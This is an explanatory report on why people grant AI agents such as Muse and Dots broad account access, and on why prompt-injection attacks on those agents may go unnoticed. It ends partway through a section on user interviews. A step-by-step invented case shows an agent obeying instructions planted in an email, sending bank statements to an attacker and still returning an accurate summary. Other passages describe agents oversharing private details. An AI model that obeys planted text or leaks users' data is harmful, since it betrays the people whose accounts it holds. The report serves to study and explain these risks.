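# Why users accept the privacy and security risks of AI agents, and why they may not notice a successful attack

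## How people give AI agents access, and how an attack on an agent can stay hidden

An AI agent is a computer system that takes actions for a person, such as reading their mail, running commands, filling in forms and buying things. It runs on a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A chatbot stops after answering a prompt, whereas an agent works in a loop that can continue while the user is asleep. The model picks an action, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which then picks the next action.

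An agent can do little for someone without access to that person's accounts. Millions of people have granted that access, and many people say they worry about leaks and attacks. Why users accept the risk is related to whether they would find out if an attacker took control of the agent, because a user who never sees the harm cannot learn from experience how large the risk is.

### What an agent can reach

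Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, both launched consumer agents in September 2026. Meta's agent, Muse, books, buys and negotiates for its user (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*). It can also call customer service (ABC News, 2026, *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent*). OpenAI's rival agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts their user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*).

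Users can give an agent access through a connector, which lets it search everything in a mailbox, calendar or file store. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that Dots can also sign in to websites through a password manager, and that a feature called Wallet lets users in the US complete purchases inside ChatGPT once they approve them. After signing in to a site, the agent acts as the user.

An example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* shows the appeal of giving an agent access. A Dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. To do this, it needs a record of the purchase and has to track the price and deal with the shop. Veronica Rivera, a security researcher at Georgia Tech, compared using an agent to "handing someone your keys and a to-do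 list" in an interview for *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026). Her point was that the agent's helpfulness and its risk both depend on what the user gives it access to.

Users tend to give an agent access to more data than its task requires. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told Grantham-Philips that someone who gives an agent a credit card account to pay for dinner also gives it years of past transactions, which it can read within seconds. The user can withdraw the access later but cannot take back what the agent has already seen. Access to a mailbox also exposes messages from friends and relatives who never agreed to share them with an agent.

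### How many people have handed over the keys

More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Muse accounts in its first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Sensor Tower, an outside market researcher, estimated a similar number of US downloads, 10.2 million, according to EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026).

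Regular use is much lower. Sensor Tower put seven-day retention in the US at 30%. On Meta's October earnings call, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that about a quarter of the people who had created a Muse now used it daily, according to a Ukrainian article, *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026). If 10 million people had created one, that would be about 2.5 million people a day. This is consistent with internal data from a few weeks after the launch, which showed that more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week, according to The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*.

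There appears to be no public count of how many people have switched on a Dot. OpenAI first sold Dots only with its $100-a-month plan, then opened them on December 2, 2026 to $20-a-month subscribers and to users in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers, including business seats, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). Roughly that many people could switch on a Dot.

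Having an account also doesn't mean that a user has connected a mailbox or bank. The evidence on these connections is thinner, but it suggests that users give deep access. Zuckerberg named linking email and calendars as a popular use, and said that Plaid, a company that connects payment apps to bank accounts, had never seen such activity with its connector on any other service. Demand for shopping through Muse was so high that he had to get the payments company Stripe to raise credit limits (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*).

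Muse's users may trust its security, as Zuckerberg concluded from all this, or they may have weighed the risk and accepted it, or not thought about it at all. Usage counts don't show which, and Meta was also promoting the app heavily. Sensor Tower estimated that the app accounted for 39% of Meta's advertising spending in October.

### Three ways it can go wrong

An agent's provider holds the user's data, which is a risk even if the agent works perfectly and nobody attacks it. *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, an analysis of an earlier OpenAI agent by the British campaign group Privacy International, pointed out that such services become more useful with more data, so their makers are always tempted to loosen the controls on it. That agent's default settings let OpenAI train its models on ordinary customers' data. Meta runs each user's Muse on a separate virtual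 machine, an isolated computer in the cloud, and promises to keep conversations separate from advertising. It also plans a version that will prevent even Meta from viewing what users put in, which suggests that the current version doesn't guarantee this.

An agent can also leak sensitive information by mistake, without an attacker. Researchers judge agents by a standard called data minimization, which means using sensitive information only where the task requires it. *Privacy and Security Challenges in AI Agents* (Chaudhuri, 2025) gives the example of an agent that needs someone's Social Security number to file their taxes but not to file their travel receipts. The talk describes AgentDAM, a benchmark that tests agents against this standard. The agents leaked a lot of sensitive information unrelated to the task, and standing instructions to be careful did not help much.

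The browser company Brave measured the same oversharing on live shopping sites. Its researchers wrote 180 shopping tasks and gave each agent a bundle of chat histories, emails or personal details, some relevant to the purchase and some not. They ran every task on two agent frameworks with three OpenAI models, for a total of 1,080 runs on Amazon and eBay. In one example from Brave's *Privacy risks of agentic oversharing on the Web*, a user wants glucose tests and has files that mention a divorce. The agent can reveal the divorce by typing it into the search box, or through what it clicks and which options it picks. This leakage through behavior was the more common kind throughout. Brave calls the oversharing "pervasive", and found that telling the agent to protect privacy did not fix it and sometimes made it worse.

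One result from that study complicates the idea that usefulness simply grows with access. When the researchers removed the irrelevant information by hand before a run, task success went *up*, by as much as 17.9%. So for one known task, less data can work better. The trouble is that a personal agent does not have one known task. Nobody can say in advance which emails next month's errands will need, so people connect the whole mailbox. (The models in the study, GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini, are well behind those of late 2026, and Brave is developing an agent of its own, so the size of the effect may not carry over.)

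Such mistakes also happen outside the laboratory. A Toronto man gave Muse an "always allow" permission that he misunderstood, and Muse used it to give his home address to a stranger who was buying his keyboard.

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, to make the agent serve the attacker. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) compares this to phishing, in which fake messages trick people into giving up passwords, except that the injection tricks the AI. The user does not have to click on anything or make a mistake. The attack is possible because a language model receives both the user's request and the emails or web pages as text, and must determine from that text which instructions to follow. OpenAI trains its models to tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones, but they do not always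 succeed.

Chaudhuri also described WASP, a test of such attacks on agents that use the web. The attacks often diverted the agents from their tasks, but the agents then failed to finish what the attacker wanted. Her team called this "security by incompetence". It is a poor defence to rely on because it weakens as agents become more capable.

### The warnings are public

These risks are publicly known. In November 2025 OpenAI described resistance to such attacks as a "hard, open problem". It had not yet seen significant adoption of the technique by attackers, but expected them to put serious time and money into it. A company can only count the attacks that somebody detects, so the lack of observed adoption is less reassuring than it sounds. Meta notes that Muse can "make mistakes or take unexpected actions". In October 2026 Apple announced new controls for its Mac computers because agents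 were accessing mail, messages and browsing history without users' full understanding. The same month Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert, told CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* that he would love the help but would not trust Muse or Dots with his email or bank details.

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, a public guidance page for users, recommends giving an agent specific instructions and only the data that a task needs. A broad request, such as to go through one's email and do whatever is necessary, makes an attack easier. Yet OpenAI promotes Dots as assistants that take on ongoing responsibilities and "find ways to help before you ask". A user who followed the safety advice strictly would give up much of the help that the subscription is meant to provide.

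### One request, step by step

Suppose a user has given an agent permission to read and send email from their mailbox. Overnight, an attacker sends the user a message containing instructions for the agent. In the morning, the user asks the agent to summarize the urgent mail. The agent's software keeps a log of the agent's actions. This case is invented, but it follows an example from OpenAI in which a user asks an agent to answer the night's email and the agent ends up sharing bank statements with an attacker.

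| Step | What the agent does | What the user sees | What only the log holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receives the request | The request | Nothing further |
| 2 | Opens the unread mail, including the attacker's message | A sign that the agent is working | The list of messages it opened |
| 3 | Treats the planted instructions as part of the job | Nothing | The planted text, in among the ordinary mail |
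| 4 | Searches the mailbox for bank statements and sends them to an outside address | Nothing, unless the product asks for approval | The search, the files, the address and the time |
| 5 | Writes the summary | An accurate list of urgent messages | The reply, straight after an email that nobody asked for |

The summary in step 5 is correct because the agent did the job as well as leaking the statements. A user who checks the summary against the inbox will find that everything matches. The Sent folder may hold a copy of the stolen statements, if the user thinks to look there. It won't if the data leaves another way, such as inside the address of a web page that the agent opens.

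The attack depends on step 4. If the agent had been allowed to read mail but not send it, it could not have emailed the statements to anyone. It needed only read permission to write a summary, but the user probably granted both permissions at once, weeks earlier, for a different task.

Some attacks work without the agent taking any extra action. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for help finding an apartment, and text planted in one listing makes the agent recommend that listing. The log would show only that the agent read some listings and recommended one. The user ends up with a worse apartment and has no reason to suspect an attack.

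### Three chances to notice

A silent compromise is a successful attack on an agent that leaves nothing the user would ordinarily notice. The mail example qualifies even though the log holds everything an investigator would want, because a user with a good summary has no reason to open the log. If the product had shown a request to send the statements and the user had clicked "allow" without reading it, the attack would still have succeeded, but it would not have been silent, because the sign was on the screen. Tests on agents can measure how often attacks leave no such sign, but finding out whether people notice the signs that do appear requires experiments on people.

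**Before an action**, the user can catch an attack through an approval request, a prompt to allow or deny a single action. OpenAI says it often designs its agents to ask before they send an email or complete a purchase. This is the best time to catch an attack, because the statements have not yet been sent. It works only if the product classes the action as serious enough to require approval, the request shows enough detail for the wrong address to stand out, and the user reads it. An "always allow" permission removes this chance for every action it covers.

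**During the work**, the user can watch the agent. OpenAI built a Watch Mode for sensitive sites such as banks. The user has to keep the browser tab open, and the agent pauses if they move away. OpenAI compares this to keeping your hands on the wheel of a self-driving car. Watching makes sense for a bank transfer, but it gives up most of the benefit of delegating. It also fits badly with Muse and Dots, which run on computers in the cloud and are meant to work while their owners do something else. Even an attentive user in the mail example would have to notice one search and one sent message among many ordinary steps.

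**After an attack**, the user can check the agent's reply, the log, the Sent folder, and any later outside signs, such as a strange charge on a card. The reply is poor evidence because it comes from the system the attacker just steered. Outside signs are more trustworthy but slower to appear, and a strange charge doesn't show that the cause was an email the agent read three weeks earlier. Reported incidents show that some attacks are discovered this way. By then the attacker has the statements for good, and the user can only limit further damage by disconnecting the agent, changing passwords and calling the bank. A user who hasn't noticed the attack does none of this, so the agent is still connected to the mailbox when the next planted message arrives.

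## Theories of why people accept a risk they know about

The user whose agent leaked the bank statements had chosen to connect the mailbox weeks earlier, and may well have known that attackers target agents. Researchers have studied choices like this since about 2000, mostly in online shops. They repeatedly found people who said that privacy mattered to them and then gave away personal data for very little, a gap called the privacy paradox since 2007. *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (Solove, 2021) describes a typical experiment from Germany, in which people could buy a DVD from either of two online stores. One store charged a euro less but asked for a date of birth and monthly income, while the other asked only for a year of birth and a favorite color. Although 95% of the shoppers had said they were interested in protecting their personal information, nearly all of them bought from the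 cheaper store.

There are four main explanations for why people accept a risk they know about: the benefits outweigh it, their judgment is biased, they don't know what they are accepting, or they feel they have no choice. More than one can apply to the same person. It still matters which has the most influence, because better information would help a user who lacks it but not one who has given up.

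### The bargain may be a good one

Privacy calculus is the theory that people disclose data when they expect the benefits to outweigh the risks. In 2006, Tamara Dinev and Paul Hart tested a version of it in *An Extended Privacy Calculus Model for E-Commerce Transactions*, using 369 people's answers about buying things online. Privacy concerns made people less willing to provide the information that a purchase required, but trust in the internet and a personal interest in what it offered could together outweigh those concerns. If so, people can worry about their privacy and still disclose data without contradicting themselves. However, the study measured what people intended to do, and a statistical fit between their answers doesn't show that they actually weigh benefits against risks. In *Balancing Value and Control*, Li and Menard (2025) proposed extending the theory to AI agents by interviewing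 people about what they would disclose and then observing what they disclose in a real task.

Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research made a blunter version of the argument about security. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009) argued that users who choose weak passwords and click through warnings are making a sensible economic decision, although experts often call them lazy. Following security advice takes everybody some effort every day, while an attack hurts only a few people a year. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users annually and each victim spends 10 hours clearing up. The average loss is six minutes per user per year. A precaution that takes more than about one second a day therefore takes more time than it saves, even if it prevents every attack.

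Herley weighed the losses from phishing against the time it takes to avoid them. He put US losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of 180 million adults online, which is less than three minutes' pay at the minimum wage. Learning to spot fake web addresses would take far longer. He thought experts missed this because they describe the worst-case harm, while users respond to the average harm. He estimated that about 0.37% of users fell for phishing each year, so the harm to a victim was about 270 times the average harm per user.

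Solove defends users on different grounds, pointing out that a survey asks about privacy in general, while a purchase involves one piece of data, one recipient and a guess about what that recipient will do with it. The German shoppers were dealing with stores bound by strict European privacy law and may have seen little danger in stating their income. Someone who gives a retailer their address for a dollar would presumably not sell it to a stalker. By the same reasoning, the millions of people with Muse accounts have shown only that they think Muse is unlikely to hurt them, and they may still care a great deal about privacy.

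Accepting a known risk can look like a good bargain. In a hypothetical example, an agent saves its user three hours a week for 50 weeks a year, and the user values that time at $20 an hour, so the benefit is $3,000 a year. If there is a 1% chance each year of an attack that costs the user $5,000, the expected loss is $50 a year. The chance of an attack would have to reach 60% a year before the expected loss matched the benefit.

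Precautions therefore look like a poor use of time. A habit that halved the risk, such as studying every approval request, would save this user $25 a year, so it would be worthwhile only if it took less than 75 minutes a year, or about a minute and a half a week.

Two changes to the example make the bargain look worse. The first is a loss too large to absorb. Suppose the user owns $100,000 and the worst attack would take $95,000 of it. Judged by the average outcome, the agent is worth accepting as long as the chance of that attack is below about 3.2% a year. But a user has only one lifetime and can't average the loss over many. Economists often model this by assuming that each halving of wealth hurts as much as the last. On that assumption, and counting the saved time as money, the user should refuse once the chance passes about 1.2%. The decision now depends on whether the true chance is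 0.5% or 2%, which an ordinary user has no way of finding out.

The other change is to count losses to the user's contacts, whose messages are also in the mailbox. If the $5,000 attack also cost 200 contacts $100 each, the total expected loss would rise from $50 to $250 a year, still far below the agent's $3,000 benefit. For the agent to do more harm than good on average, the attack would have to cost the contacts more than about $295,000 in total. A loss that large is hard to imagine for most private mailboxes, though easier to imagine for an accountant's.

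Counting the contacts' losses raises the amount of care worth taking. The habit that halves the risk is then worth seven and a half minutes a week instead of one and a half. The extra six minutes protect other people, so a self-interested user won't spend them. Economists call a loss that falls on others an externality. Because of it, a user can calculate correctly and still be too careless from everyone else's point of view.

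Herley's argument has a further weakness when applied to agents. He trusted users' judgment partly because they had collectively ignored a lot of advice and seen little harm result. That is a fair test for attacks that empty a bank account, because the victims notice, but users can't learn from experience how much harm is done by attacks they never see. Their protection against financial loss also depended on noticing. As Herley explained, US rules capped a customer's liability for unauthorized transfers at $50 if the customer reported the loss within two days of discovering it. And a refund can't undo the theft of private information, such as a medical letter.

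### Judgment may be biased

The economist Alessandro Acquisti accepted that people may understand the risk and still act against their own interests. In a survey, the effort of protecting yourself and the harm it would prevent both lie in the future. When the moment comes, the effort is *now* and the harm is still later. Acquisti (2004), in *Privacy in Electronic Commerce and the Economics of Immediate Gratification*, applied a standard economic model of this pull toward the present:

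value today = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is the benefit or cost a person experiences now, u₁ is what they will experience in the next period, and so on. δ represents ordinary patience and reduces the weight of future benefits and costs at a steady rate. β, between 0 and 1, represents the bias toward the present. If β is 1, the person's plans stay consistent over time. If β is one half, every future benefit or cost counts for half as much as it would without the bias.

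Acquisti illustrated the result with made-up numbers. A person can pay for protection now, or wait and face an expected harm in the next period. Both the cost of protection and the expected harm grow over time. The last row shows how large the harm feels to somebody with a β of one half, ignoring ordinary discounting.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of protecting yourself now | 5 | 6 | 8 |
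| Expected harm next period if you don't | 7 | 9 | 15 |
| How large that harm feels now | 3.5 | 4.5 | 7.5 |

A person with no bias acts immediately, when the effort is 5. A biased person who doesn't know about the bias always plans to act next time, because the effort always feels larger than the harm, and ends up facing the 15. A biased person who knows about the bias realizes in period 2 that if they wait now, they will wait again. The eventual 15 already feels like 7.5, so they act then, when the effort is 6.

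All three people know the exact size of the risk, so the model fits a user who sincerely intends to review the agent's permissions next weekend. It also implies that more warnings will do little, because this user already believes them.

Other biases distort people's estimate of the risk itself. Acquisti lists optimism bias, the belief that one's own risk is lower than that of other people in the same position. He also describes people's difficulty with cumulative risks. Young smokers, for example, may understand that smoking is dangerous in the long run without seeing how the small risk of each cigarette adds to that danger. People may misjudge an agent's permissions in the same way. Calendar access looks harmless, and so does the next connector, but an attacker who controls the agent gets all of them at once.

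Usefulness can also make a thing seem safe. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues found that people tend to see technologies they like as both high in benefit and low in risk, although large benefits and large risks often go together. They proposed that people base both judgments on a general good or bad feeling about the technology, a shortcut called the affect heuristic. People who were told that a technology had large benefits tended to lower their estimate of its risk, though they had learned nothing about the risk. An agent that gets its user a $300 refund on a television may come to seem safer for the same reason, even though the refund has no bearing on whether the agent would obey instructions planted in an email.

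This complicates privacy calculus, which treats benefit and risk as separate quantities that a person compares. Users who report large benefits and small risks may seem to have compared them, when both reports reflect the same feeling.

Ignacio Cofone, a law professor at Oxford, doubts that temptation explains much of the privacy paradox. He argues that people who face an unknown risk can also appear to change their minds, even without any bias. His test in Cofone (2026), *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, separates the two explanations by what people will pay for. People who expect to be tempted should pay to commit early, like a gambler who leaves the credit card at home, while people who are unsure about the risk should pay to keep their options open until they know more.

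Cofone offered 357 people a Starbucks voucher worth $7 if they let a promotional website publish their name and favorite drink, or $5 if they kept those private. They could decide immediately or wait a week for more information about the website, and the vouchers arrived at the same time either way. Waiting reduced the voucher by a dollar in one group, and deciding immediately did so in another. In the control group, the timing of the decision didn't affect the amount.

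The direct comparison gave a weak result. When waiting cost a dollar, 14.4% of the group (17 people) still waited, and when deciding early cost a dollar, 10% (12 people) still locked in the private voucher. Chance could easily produce that gap. Cofone puts more weight on how much each charge changed people's choices. Charging for early decisions raised the share who waited from 22% in the control group to 61%, while charging for waiting lowered it only to 14%. But 78% of the control group had decided early, so many more people could switch to waiting than away from it. Relative to those starting points, about half of the early deciders and about a third of the waiters switched. Anyone who simply wanted the extra dollar would also have switched.

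The experiment's results therefore favor uncertainty as the explanation but don't rule out temptation. Cofone acknowledges that the experiment also leaves open whether people are tempted by the *service* that collects their data. With agents, the service is probably the stronger temptation, because users want to save time and have no particular wish to disclose anything.

### Users may not know what they are accepting

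A person can know that agents are risky in general without knowing that a stranger can attack their agent just by sending an email. To judge the risk, a user would need to know what the agent can reach, how often attacks succeed and what an attacker could do with the access. Acquisti doubted that people have this kind of information even about ordinary websites. He wrote that privacy invasions can be invisible and that people often discover the harm only afterwards. Some of the odds, such as the chance that somebody will misuse today's data in five years, are close to guesswork for anyone.

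The law doesn't require users to understand much. According to Turow, Lelkes and colleagues (2023), companies in the United States may usually take and use people's data if their privacy policies disclose this. US law treats consent as implicit, and opting out is complicated. European rules require people to opt in, but people can click "agree" without understanding the consequences. The Toronto man who misunderstood his "always allow" permission had still consented in this sense.

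Cofone goes further and argues that the uncertainty is structural, meaning that it comes from what companies and attackers do out of sight, so users can't remove it by being diligent. This uncertainty can make sensible choices look like a lapse of self-control. Suppose somebody can have $100 now or $150 in a year, and doesn't know how likely the person promising the $150 is to go bankrupt. They may sensibly take the $100. Offered $100 in three months or $150 in fifteen, the same person may sensibly prefer the $150, since both payments now carry the unknown risk.

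The reasoning is less convincing when the uncertain event is a harm instead of a payment. Cofone suggests that people give a vague future harm less weight than the definite nuisance of adjusting their settings, and may reason that if nothing bad has happened yet, perhaps nothing will. This is a plausible description of how people think, but it doesn't justify accepting the risk. Not knowing the odds of a harm is no reason to treat them as low, and a cautious person could just as well refuse the risk.

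*The Tradeoff Fallacy* (Turow, Hennessy and Draper, 2015) reports an American survey in which people who knew more about how marketers use personal data were more likely to accept a discount in exchange for it. This is evidence against ignorance as the main explanation, because if ignorance were the main reason people disclose data, those who knew more should be less willing to do so. The finding is a correlation and concerns discounts, so it doesn't settle the matter for agents. Someone can know how stores build customer profiles without knowing what a planted instruction can do. Still, the finding suggests that explaining the risk may not be enough.

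Users would also need time to learn all this. Solove cites an estimate that reading every privacy notice relevant to one person would take about 201 hours a year. At the $20 an hour in the earlier example, that time is worth $4,020, which is more than the agent saves.

### Users may feel they have no choice

Solove himself responds to these demands by giving up. He used to spend a lot of time trying to stop companies from mailing him catalogs, but he quit because the catalogs kept multiplying. He considers resignation rational for people who can't do enough to make a difference, however much they know.

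Draper and Turow (2019), in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, gave the name "digital resignation" to the condition of people who want to control the information that companies hold about them but feel unable to. They consider this resignation rational, and argue that routine corporate practices encourage the sense of helplessness, which then benefits companies. Grover, Widera and Ananny (2025), in *Data disaffection*, develop this idea by looking at how institutions, as well as individuals, come to accept data accumulation as inevitable.

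The 2015 survey offers some support. Turow and colleagues found that more than half of Americans did not want to lose control over their information but believed they already had. Somebody who believes this expects to lose their privacy whether or not they take a discount, so taking it isn't really a trade. In the earlier example, a resigned user doesn't subtract $50 from the agent's $3,000, because they think the $50 is gone either way.

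Resignation is a less plausible explanation when the product is as new and optional as Muse or Dots. People don't usually pay a monthly subscription, as Dots users do, for something they feel powerless to refuse. Resignation may explain why a user lets one more company read their mail, since their email provider already holds it. It is a weaker explanation for letting an agent send mail and spend money, because those powers are new and no earlier loss of privacy made them inevitable. The argument would be much stronger for a worker whose employer requires an agent, or if agents became the only practical way to deal with a bank or an airline.

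### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Satisfied and resigned users both use the app every day, but the two explanations imply that different changes would make them more careful and that they would react differently to discovering a loss.

| Explanation | What should make users more careful | What should make little difference | Likely reaction to a visible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bargain is good | Larger losses, or less time saved | A new wording of the same facts | "It was still worth it" |
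| Judgment is biased | Protection that takes no effort at the moment of choice | More facts about a risk they already accept | "I kept meaning to fix that" |
| Users don't know | A clear account of what the agent can reach and how attacks work | A general reminder to be careful | "I had no idea it could do that" |
| Users feel they have no choice | An equally useful agent that exposes less | Warnings that they can't act on | "It was bound to happen" |

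Cofone thinks that people who complain about data misuse mostly sound surprised, and seldom sound regretful about a failure of self-control, though he admits that this is a casual observation. People are also bad at identifying their own motives, so experiments that vary one condition at a time, including those on disclosure and delegation, are better evidence than users' own explanations. One useful experiment would be to tell people only about an agent's benefits and then ask them how risky it is. If their risk estimates fell, that would be evidence for the bias Slovic described, and against the idea that people weigh benefits and risks separately.

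Protective default settings are a less decisive test of why people accept risks than they seem. Users may leave a safe default alone to avoid effort, as Acquisti's model predicts. They may also take the default as advice from somebody who knows more, which would suggest that they lacked information.

### What a clean record teaches

These theories don't cover what happens after the first day of use. A user who misjudged the risk at first might correct that judgment with experience, and most people would feel entitled to relax after months without any apparent problems. How much they should relax depends on whether they would have noticed a problem.

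In another invented example, an attacker compromises a user's agent either once in every 1,000 tasks or once in every 100,000, and the user initially thinks the two rates are equally likely. The agent then completes 1,000 tasks without the user noticing a compromise. If r is the risk per task and v is the share of compromises that the user notices, the chance of this happening is (1 − rv)¹⁰⁰⁰.

| | Chance of a clean record at 1 in 1,000 | Chance of a clean record at 1 in 100,000 | How far the record favors the lower risk |
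|---|---|---|---|
| User notices every compromise | 36.8% | 99.0% | 2.7 to 1 |
| User notices 5% of compromises | 95.1% | 99.95% | 1.05 to 1 |

If every compromise were visible, the user could take the clean record as grounds to raise their confidence in the lower risk from 50% to 73%. If only 5% were visible, they should raise it only to 51%, because an agent at the higher risk would nearly always produce a clean record too.

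Now suppose that the user would notice only 5% of compromises but assumes they would notice every one. They cut their estimate of the average risk by about 45%, when the record justifies a cut of about 2%. The mistake comes from their assumption about what they would have noticed, not from bad arithmetic, greed, laziness or resignation. If their agent is at the higher risk, there is about a 61% chance that an attacker has already compromised it at least once without their noticing.

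This misplaced confidence can play a part in any of the four explanations. A user who weighs risks against benefits will underestimate the risks. An optimistic user will feel justified, and a user who never understood the risk will have nothing to prompt them to look into it. The confidence may also lead people to check less, so they would notice a smaller share of compromises. Psychologists call reduced checking of a usually reliable system automation complacency.

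A noticed compromise is far more informative than the absence of one. One noticed compromise in the 1,000 tasks would favor the higher risk by about 37 to 1 if users noticed every compromise, and by about 95 to 1 if they noticed 5% of them. At 5%, users would need 20,000 tasks with no noticed compromise to learn as much as they would from 1,000 if they noticed every compromise. At 20 tasks a day, that would take almost three years, by which time the agent, its permissions and the attacks on it would all have changed.

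## Surveys and interviews: what users say about the risk

The four explanations differ on what users believe, so it makes sense to ask users. The most detailed surveys cover chatbots rather than agents, but they show what people were willing to give a system used mostly for conversation.

### What chatbot users share and fear

Grosse and Ebert (2025) screened 3,270 UK adults in June and July 2024 for *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*. The sample closely matched the population by age, gender and ethnicity. About a third used a chatbot at least once a week, and 906 of these regular users gave usable answers to the main questionnaire.

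Users could let an attacker in if they both give a chatbot content that somebody else wrote and connect the chatbot to other programs. At work, 39% of surveyed users had done the first, 24% the second, and 12% both. In their free time, the figures were 35%, 16% and 8%. The habits tend to go together, since about half of the people who had connected a program had also put in outside content. Only about 6% had connected their email.

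A chatbot user has to do both things to be exposed in this way, but a user who lets an agent read their mailbox is exposed by that decision alone, because anybody can send the agent text by email. Few regular chatbot users had taken that step in 2024, whereas Zuckerberg named linking email as a popular use of Muse.

Concern about privacy and security did little to predict who took these risks. Grosse and Ebert tested whether such concern, technical confidence and other traits predicted who connected programs. At work, the only significant predictor was whether the employer allowed chatbots. In people's free time, nothing predicted it reliably. Concern did help to predict who regularly removed sensitive details from what they typed at work. This would make sense if people think privacy depends on what they type. But an agent's user may type very little, because they connect an account once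 and the agent then reads the information in it.

In addition, 54% of the users didn't know that a provider could use their data to improve its model, and 76% weren't sure whether they could opt out.

Non-users worry more than users. For *AI is from the devil*, Zufferey, Gaballah and colleagues surveyed 422 people in several countries, 121 of whom didn't use chatbots. Three-quarters of the non-users would be at least moderately worried if a chatbot service had data about their physical health, compared with less than half of the users. Worry doesn't seem to be the main reason non-users stay away, though. When they explained in their own words why they didn't use chatbots, 65% said they had no need or opportunity, and only 10% mentioned a lack of trust.

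Users may report less worry because people who worry less are more likely to start using chatbots, because months of use without a visible problem reassure them, or because they don't want to admit to doing something they consider risky. The survey asked each person about their worries only once, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

Users' answers about quitting are harder to reconcile with their behavior. When describing what would make them stop, 53% gave privacy reasons, such as a leak or the sale of their data. As Zufferey and colleagues point out, some of the conditions people named already hold. Several said they would leave if a service stored their personal data, which chatbot services can do with anything a user types. These users either didn't know this or didn't mean what they said. The question also came near the end of a 15-minute questionnaire about sensitive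 data, which may have prompted people to think about privacy.

Concrete examples brought out more unease than general categories. Among people who used only online chatbots, 65% were at most slightly worried about a service having data on their political views, but only 20% were very or extremely comfortable sharing a list of how they had voted. The gap partly reflects the wording, since one question measured worry and the other comfort. Still, "access to your email" is also a general category, and a user might feel differently about a list of what the mailbox holds.

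### Polls about agents

SEON, a company that sells fraud prevention, published a poll of 2,026 US adults in November 2026. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that 68% said they used an AI agent at least once a week for a personal task. Yet 50% were uncomfortable with an agent using their credit card, even for a purchase they had requested. Only 15% would share financial information with an agent, and 43% weren't confident they could tell whether an agent's request for information or account access was legitimate. SEON has a commercial interest in such worries, and its chief executive used the results to promote its products.

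Other polls make the 68% hard to believe. Conjointly, a Sydney market research firm with less obvious reason to want a particular answer, asked 1,385 American adults whether they would consider using a personal AI agent, and only 32% said they would (Laguilles, 2026, *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds*). Two independent sources help explain the discrepancy: a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults by Pew Research Center (2026) and a November 2025 poll of 1,090 adults in NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026).

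| Poll | What Americans said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| SEON | They use an AI agent at least weekly for a personal task | 68% |
| Pew Research Center | They interact with AI of any kind at least several times a week | 66% |
| NORC | They use AI at least weekly for personal activities | 37% |
| Conjointly | They would consider using a personal AI agent | 32% |

The NORC poll is a year older than SEON's, and weekly use was rising quickly, from 26% in April 2025. Still, the share of Americans who use agents every week is unlikely to be twice the share who would consider using one. SEON's figure is close to the share who say they interact with AI in any form, so many of its respondents probably counted chatbots or voice assistants as agents. For comparison, Muse's 10 million accounts equal about 3% of adults in the US and Canada.

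The poll therefore doesn't show that worried users hand over their accounts anyway, as the privacy paradox would predict. Many of the people who dislike the idea of handing over a card may never have used a system that could take one. Even SEON's own figures don't show how many people both use agents and fear them. With 68% in one group and 50% in the other, the overlap could be anywhere from 18% to 50% of respondents. A poll would have to report worry and access for the same people to show the paradox.

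Survey answers about letting AI spend money depend heavily on the wording. MediaPost's *Study* (2026) reports a survey by the marketing agency Croud in which 69% of Americans were "open to" AI making purchases for them. When Conjointly asked Australians which tasks they would let an agent do *without checking first*, only 7% chose making a purchase. A quarter would let it add items to a shopping list, and half wouldn't let it do any of the ten tasks.

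*Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent* (Hale, 2026) describes research by the consulting firm Accenture. In that research, 74% of people trusted a personal agent more than their best friend, but only about 10% trusted agents to complete transactions without approval.

Most people who like the idea of an agent that buys things seem to expect an approval request to protect them. *Most Americans are OK with AI managing their money* (Randall, 2026) describes a survey by FIS, a financial technology company, in which most Americans were comfortable with AI monitoring their money but not spending it. They may be overlooking the risk to their privacy, because an agent that can't buy anything still reads every transaction.

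Questions about specific tasks, such as writing an email, are easier for respondents to understand than questions about "agents". YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an independent poll of 1,082 US adults in April 2026, asked about a long list of tasks. It found that 20% had used AI to write an email to someone, 23% would consider it, and 52% would not. Using AI to write an email is a much smaller step than giving it access to a mailbox. A similar poll that asked which accounts people had connected to an agent, and whether the agent could send messages as well as read them, would be more useful than any of the agent polls above.

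### What users think an agent can reach

Polls give people a fixed set of answers, so they reveal little about how users picture an agent. For *What Did It Actually Do?*, Peng and Li (2026) interviewed 16 people aged 20 to 38 about OpenClaw, an agent that can run commands and change files on its user's computer. Users can extend it with add-ons called skills. Several of those interviewed had used OpenClaw or something similar, while others had only considered it or heard about it.

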